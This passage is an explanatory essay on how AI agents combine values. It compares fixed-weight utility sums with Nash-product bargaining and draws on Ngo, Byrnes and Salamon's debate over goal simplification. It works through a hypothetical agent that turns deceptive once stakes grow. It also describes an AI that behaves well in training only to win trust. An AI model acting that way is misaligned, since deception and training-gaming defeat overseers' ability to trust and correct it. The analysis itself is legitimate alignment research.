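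Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, describes a related hypothesis in a comment on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, which Anna Salamon posted in 2024. Under this hypothesis, if a mind cares a little about the distant future and a lot about acting virtuously, the first concern will squash the second as the mind becomes smarter and more reflective. Byrnes doubts this, and he wasn't persuaded by someone's suggestion that virtue turns out to be fuzzy when one thinks hard about it, while the state of the distant future is easier to pin down. He thinks many desires survive reflection, because an agent that still cares about something will rate a plan to stop caring about it badly.

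The worry combines three claims: that the agent ends up with one utility function, that this function is simple to describe, and that the outcomes serve only one of the original values. Fixing the weights gives the agent one utility function but does little to make that function simple. Whether the outcomes then serve only one value depends on the agent's options.

### A single function can be complicated

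A weighted sum is one function, but to calculate it the agent still needs every utility function it had before. An agent with fifty values needs fifty utility functions and forty-nine ratios between their weights. A menu maximizer needs the same fifty functions, forty-nine ratios between their powers, and fifty utility levels for the disagreement point. So fixing the weights saves only those fifty utility levels. Nearly all the complexity is in specifying what counts as health, learning or kindness, and both agents have to store that.

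Nor does the switch drop any value from the sum, because the supporting weights of a Nash outcome are all positive.

Satisfying the VNM axioms doesn't make an agent's preferences simple either. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes some utility function. One commenter on Salamon's post complains that the axioms allow almost any preferences, as long as the agent's utilities are linear in probability.

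Having simple goals is also different from having a single goal. In reply to a reader, Ngo wrote that he never argues that a superintelligent AI would have a single goal. His argument is meant to explain why some of its goals would be as simple as making squiggles, however many goals it has. Conversely, an agent could have fifty complicated utility functions and still spend all its resources on one of them.

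### Dividing a shared resource

Suppose an agent has three values with equal powers and 100 units of a resource, such as hours, to divide among them. At the disagreement point, each value receives nothing. At first, each unit yields the same gain for each value. The product of their gains is largest when each value gets a third of the resource, and the supporting weights are 1, 1 and 1. The agent fixes these weights. Later, its options change so that each unit yields three times as much as before for the first value, twice as much for the second, and the same as before for the third.

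If returns are constant, so that the hundredth unit does as much good as the first, the agent now maximizes 3*r*₁ + 2*r*₂ + *r*₃, where *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the amounts the three values receive. It gives all 100 units to the first value. Economists call this a corner solution, because the best choice is at the edge of what is possible. Even if the yields had changed only to 1.01, 1 and 1, the first value would still have received everything.

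Fixed weights would not reduce many values to one simple goal if each value had diminishing returns. Suppose each value's gain depends on the square root of the amount it receives, and the agent maximizes 3√*r*₁ + 2√*r*₂ + √*r*₃. At the best division, one more unit must add the same amount to the sum wherever it goes, so 3/(2√*r*₁), 2/(2√*r*₂) and 1/(2√*r*₃) must be equal. The square roots are then in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, and the amounts are in the ratio 9 to 4 to 1. If the weights were 1.01, 1 and 1 instead, the first value would receive 33.8% of the total, compared with 33.3% under equal weights.

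The table shows how the division under fixed weights depends on how quickly returns diminish.

| Gain from *r* units | First value | Second value | Third value | Each value's share under the Nash product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| proportional to *r* | 100% | 0 | 0 | 33.3% |
| proportional to *r*^0.9 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.002% | 33.3% |
| proportional to *r*^0.75 | 82.7% | 16.3% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
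| proportional to √*r* | 64.3% | 28.6% | 7.1% | 33.3% |

A menu maximizer's choice doesn't depend on the scale of the gains, so it keeps dividing the resource equally, even though this makes the total gain smaller. With square-root returns, the gains add up to 34.6 under equal division and 37.4 under fixed weights. But the third value gains 5.8 under equal division and only 2.7 under fixed weights.

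The square root favors values with small weights, because its slope is infinite at zero and it is always worth giving each value at least a little of the resource. If the slope at zero is finite, the agent may give a value nothing until it has enough of the resource. Suppose the weighted gains are 3 log(1 + *r*₁), 2 log(1 + *r*₂) and log(1 + *r*₃). An agent with half a unit or less gives it all to the first value. With more than half a unit it also serves the second, and with more than three units it serves all of them. So an agent with fixed weights can serve more of its values as it gets richer.

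### One value at a time

A corner solution in one situation doesn't mean the agent neglects its other values overall. Suppose returns are constant and the agent faces three equally likely situations. A unit of the resource yields 3, 2 and 1 for the three values in the first situation, 1, 3 and 2 in the second, and 2, 1 and 3 in the third. With equal weights, the agent gives all 100 units to the first value in the first situation, to the second value in the second, and to the third value in the third. Each value gains 300 a third of the time, or 100 on average. If the agent always divided the resource equally, each value would average only 66.7.

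Anyone who watched this agent in a single situation would think it had only one value. The same is true of the agent in Garrabrant's five worlds, which either plays all day or works all day. Both agents concentrate on one value at a time because doing so satisfies every value better.

A value loses out permanently only if another repeatedly comes out ahead in a way the agent didn't account for when it set the weights. This happened in the series of worlds where work always achieved the most and the agent never played again.

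### Could a weak concern for the future take over?

Fixed weights are one way the hypothesis that Byrnes doubts could come true. Suppose an agent cares about health, which has square-root returns, and about the distant future, where returns are constant because there is always room for more. It maximizes 3√*x* + 0.1*y*, where *x* is the amount of resource it spends on health and *y* the amount on the future. Another unit spent on health adds 3/(2√*x*) to the sum, and this gain falls to 0.1 when *x* reaches 225. The agent therefore spends its first 225 units on health and the rest on the future.

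| Total resource | Fixed weights: health | Fixed weights: future | Nash product: health | Nash product: future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 33 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 225 | 775 | 333 | 667 |
| 1,000,000 | 225 | 999,775 | 333,333 | 666,667 |

The concern for the future has no effect on what the agent does while resources are scarce, but once they are plentiful, the agent devotes over 99.9% of them to the future. Health keeps its 225 units, and only its share shrinks. An equal-power Nash product would give health a third of the resources at every scale, because doubling what health receives raises its gain by 41%, while doubling what the future receives doubles the future's gain.

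The concern for virtue in Byrnes's example is more vulnerable, because virtue may require the agent to pass up opportunities rather than spend resources. Suppose an honest plan scores 10 on honesty and secures 60% of some amount *F* for the future, while a deceptive plan scores 2 on honesty and secures all of *F*. With equal weights, the agent deceives once *F* exceeds 20. If honesty has a hundred times the weight, the agent deceives once *F* exceeds 2,000. A heavier weight raises the threshold, but no weight prevents deception if *F* can grow without limit.

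A product maximizer stays honest, since 10 × 0.6*F* is more than 2 × *F* however large *F* is, and no lottery between the two plans does better. It stays honest because it ignores the size of the stakes. Ignoring the stakes also led Jenny, in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, to toss a coin over decisions that mattered far more to one moral theory than to the other. Whether this is desirable depends on whether the large stakes are a temptation to be dishonest or a good reason to be.

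An additive agent is also safe if the future's utility has a low enough ceiling. With the heavier weight on honesty, the agent never deceives if *F* can't exceed 2,000. Ngo's argument originally concerned goals with no upper limit. After Garrabrant pointed out that unbounded utility functions violate constraints on rational preference, Ngo changed it to concern goals that apply very broadly. A broad goal can still have constant returns over a vast range, so a ceiling helps only if it is low compared with the utility at stake in the other values.

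The agent could also have set its weights expecting large stakes. If it had foreseen that *F* would be a million, the formula would have given weights of 1/10 for honesty and 1/600,000 for the future, and the honest plan would win. The weak concern dominates the agent's choices when the agent sets its weights while it can achieve little and keeps them after it becomes powerful.

### Pressures on the values themselves

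Most of Ngo's argument doesn't depend on how the agent combines its values. Compression would act on the utility functions, and an agent that maximizes a product has those too. A Nash product can guarantee something to each of the agent's values, but only for as long as the agent has them. If the agent comes to see honesty as merely a means to welfare, honesty is no longer a separate value, and neither a weight in a sum nor an exponent in a product will preserve it.

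Training could have a similar effect. Ngo describes an AI that behaves well in training only because it wants people to trust it. Its behavior then depends very little on its actual goals, so a training method that favors simpler representations could simplify those goals without visibly changing its behavior.

An agent may also come to believe that something it values doesn't exist. *Coalitional agency* gives the example of a medieval believer whose highest goal is for their soul to go to heaven. After becoming smarter, they conclude that souls and heaven don't exist. They can give up the goal, adapt it (perhaps to avoiding torture while alive), or go on acting on ever more convoluted hypotheticals in which God exists. Fixing a weight on heaven wouldn't settle which of these to do.

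The rule for combining values does matter once the values have become simple. The goals that Ngo considers simplest count every squiggle equally, so they have constant returns. An agent that added up several such goals with fixed weights would usually serve only one of them in each situation, which is called a corner solution. An agent that maximized the product of the same goals would divide its resources among them. This would keep it from pursuing a single goal, though the result might still be a universe with several kinds of squiggle.

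The two kinds of agent also differ in how readily they would drop a value to save resources. Saving storage and processing is one of the reasons Byrnes takes from the book *Superintelligence* for an agent to change its own goals. In the example with square-root returns, the best weighted sum is √14 × √*R* with all three values and √13 × √*R* with only the first two, where *R* is the total resource. The additive agent would therefore forget the third value if doing so increased its resources by more than a thirteenth, or about 7.7%. A product maximizer wouldn't forget it for any increase, because the third value would gain nothing and the product would be zero. Byrnes guesses that such savings will matter less to powerful AIs than to people.

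Competition between agents is another pressure. Byrnes argues that, other things equal, agents that care only about the distant future will outcompete those that also care about something else, where outcompeting means having more effect on that future. An AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also wants humans to stay in control. This is true whichever rule the second AI uses to combine its values, but the rule affects how many resources it diverts from the future. With a million units of resource, the agent with fixed weights in the table above diverts 225 units, and the product maximizer diverts a third of the million.

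Salamon isn't sure that the single-minded agents would win in the ordinary sense. A mind that wants only to map one branch of mathematics might find it useful to map other branches too. Since supervision takes resources, it might do better to create researchers who are interested in mathematics in general and let them work unsupervised. It would then have a large effect on the future by filling it with minds that don't share its goal.

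### Coalitions as an alternative

Ngo thinks an AI might resist the pressure towards simplicity. He suggests treating an agent's goals as subagents that pursue their own interests, and the drive to systematize as a separate goal that bargains with the rest. Outside incentives affect the strength of each goal's bargaining position. In this view, goals still change over time, but the result depends heavily on where the agent started. A crude early goal can keep its influence if it secured that influence before the others became sophisticated, much as Ngo's childhood goals still affect what he does.

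In this model, squiggle-maximization occurs only in the limit where the drive to systematize has an arbitrarily strong bargaining position. Ngo hasn't formalized the idea, but a Nash product behaves as he describes. If parties with fixed bargaining powers divide a resource with constant returns, each party's share equals its power. A drive with a power of 0.9 would get 90% of the resource, and the other goals would get the rest. In a weighted sum, the drive would get everything if its weight times its yield were higher than any other goal's.

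Ngo admits that each part of the model is open to objection. The assumption that subagents understand their own situation is speculative, and it is less plausible for smaller subagents. Nothing outside the agent enforces the bargains, and a later version of the agent may find that an earlier, more ignorant version made a promise that requires giving up a great deal. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past promises can't expect its future self to keep its present ones, so many agents might settle on keeping their promises. He adds that a smarter agent has more resources than its past selves did, so it can often satisfy them with a small share of what it has.

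He also worries that consulting many subagents on every decision would make an agent dysfunctional, as happens in organizations whose departments become entangled. Fixed weights avoid this, because the agent can make each decision separately without bargaining again. Ngo has since described expected utility maximizers as centralized agents, which are more efficient, and contrasted them with distributed agents, which are more robust in situations nobody predicted. He hopes to find a kind of agent with both advantages.

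### Is a VNM agent the only stable result?

Salamon asks whether almost any mind would become a VNM agent if it were smart enough. She guesses that several simple mathematical patterns describe how to be a mind, and that each reinforces itself for a while. People who believe they should follow one of these patterns, such as maximizing expected utility, get better at following it.

She compares the VNM theorem to a result in physics that assumes a frictionless plane. In her view, applying it to real minds ignores the benefits and drawbacks of running a mind one way rather than another. For example, a person may gain friends by adopting the ethics those friends want, and a company that hires brilliant young scientists often has to pay a lot extra to be sure they won't disrupt its goals. She adds that a mind may consist of many small agents that stay together only if the whole treats them fairly,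 and that the best way to treat them fairly may violate the independence axiom.

One commenter replied that the axioms depend on only one of these assumptions, independence. Salamon answered that the axioms describe an agent with preferences, and that they are hard to apply without a mind stable enough to keep its preferences for some time.

Others in the discussion defended the axioms because violating them invites exploitation. One said that he may not know what he ultimately cares about, but he still won't pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and another straight back, unless he really enjoys taxi rides. Byrnes replied that this argument works for someone who cares only about the state of the world in the distant future, but that someone who also cares about how they act can be told they are exploitable and still say, "OK, but I still want to behave that way". Another commenter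 feared that self-modifying AIs would move towards narrow consequentialism anyway, because an agent that pursues consequences has a reason to strengthen that tendency.

The threat of exploitation pushes a menu maximizer to choose consistently, but an agent can do that with any number of values. The commenter who wrote about taxis thinks the resulting utility function would have many dimensions, and that the agent needn't know the function or calculate it when making decisions.
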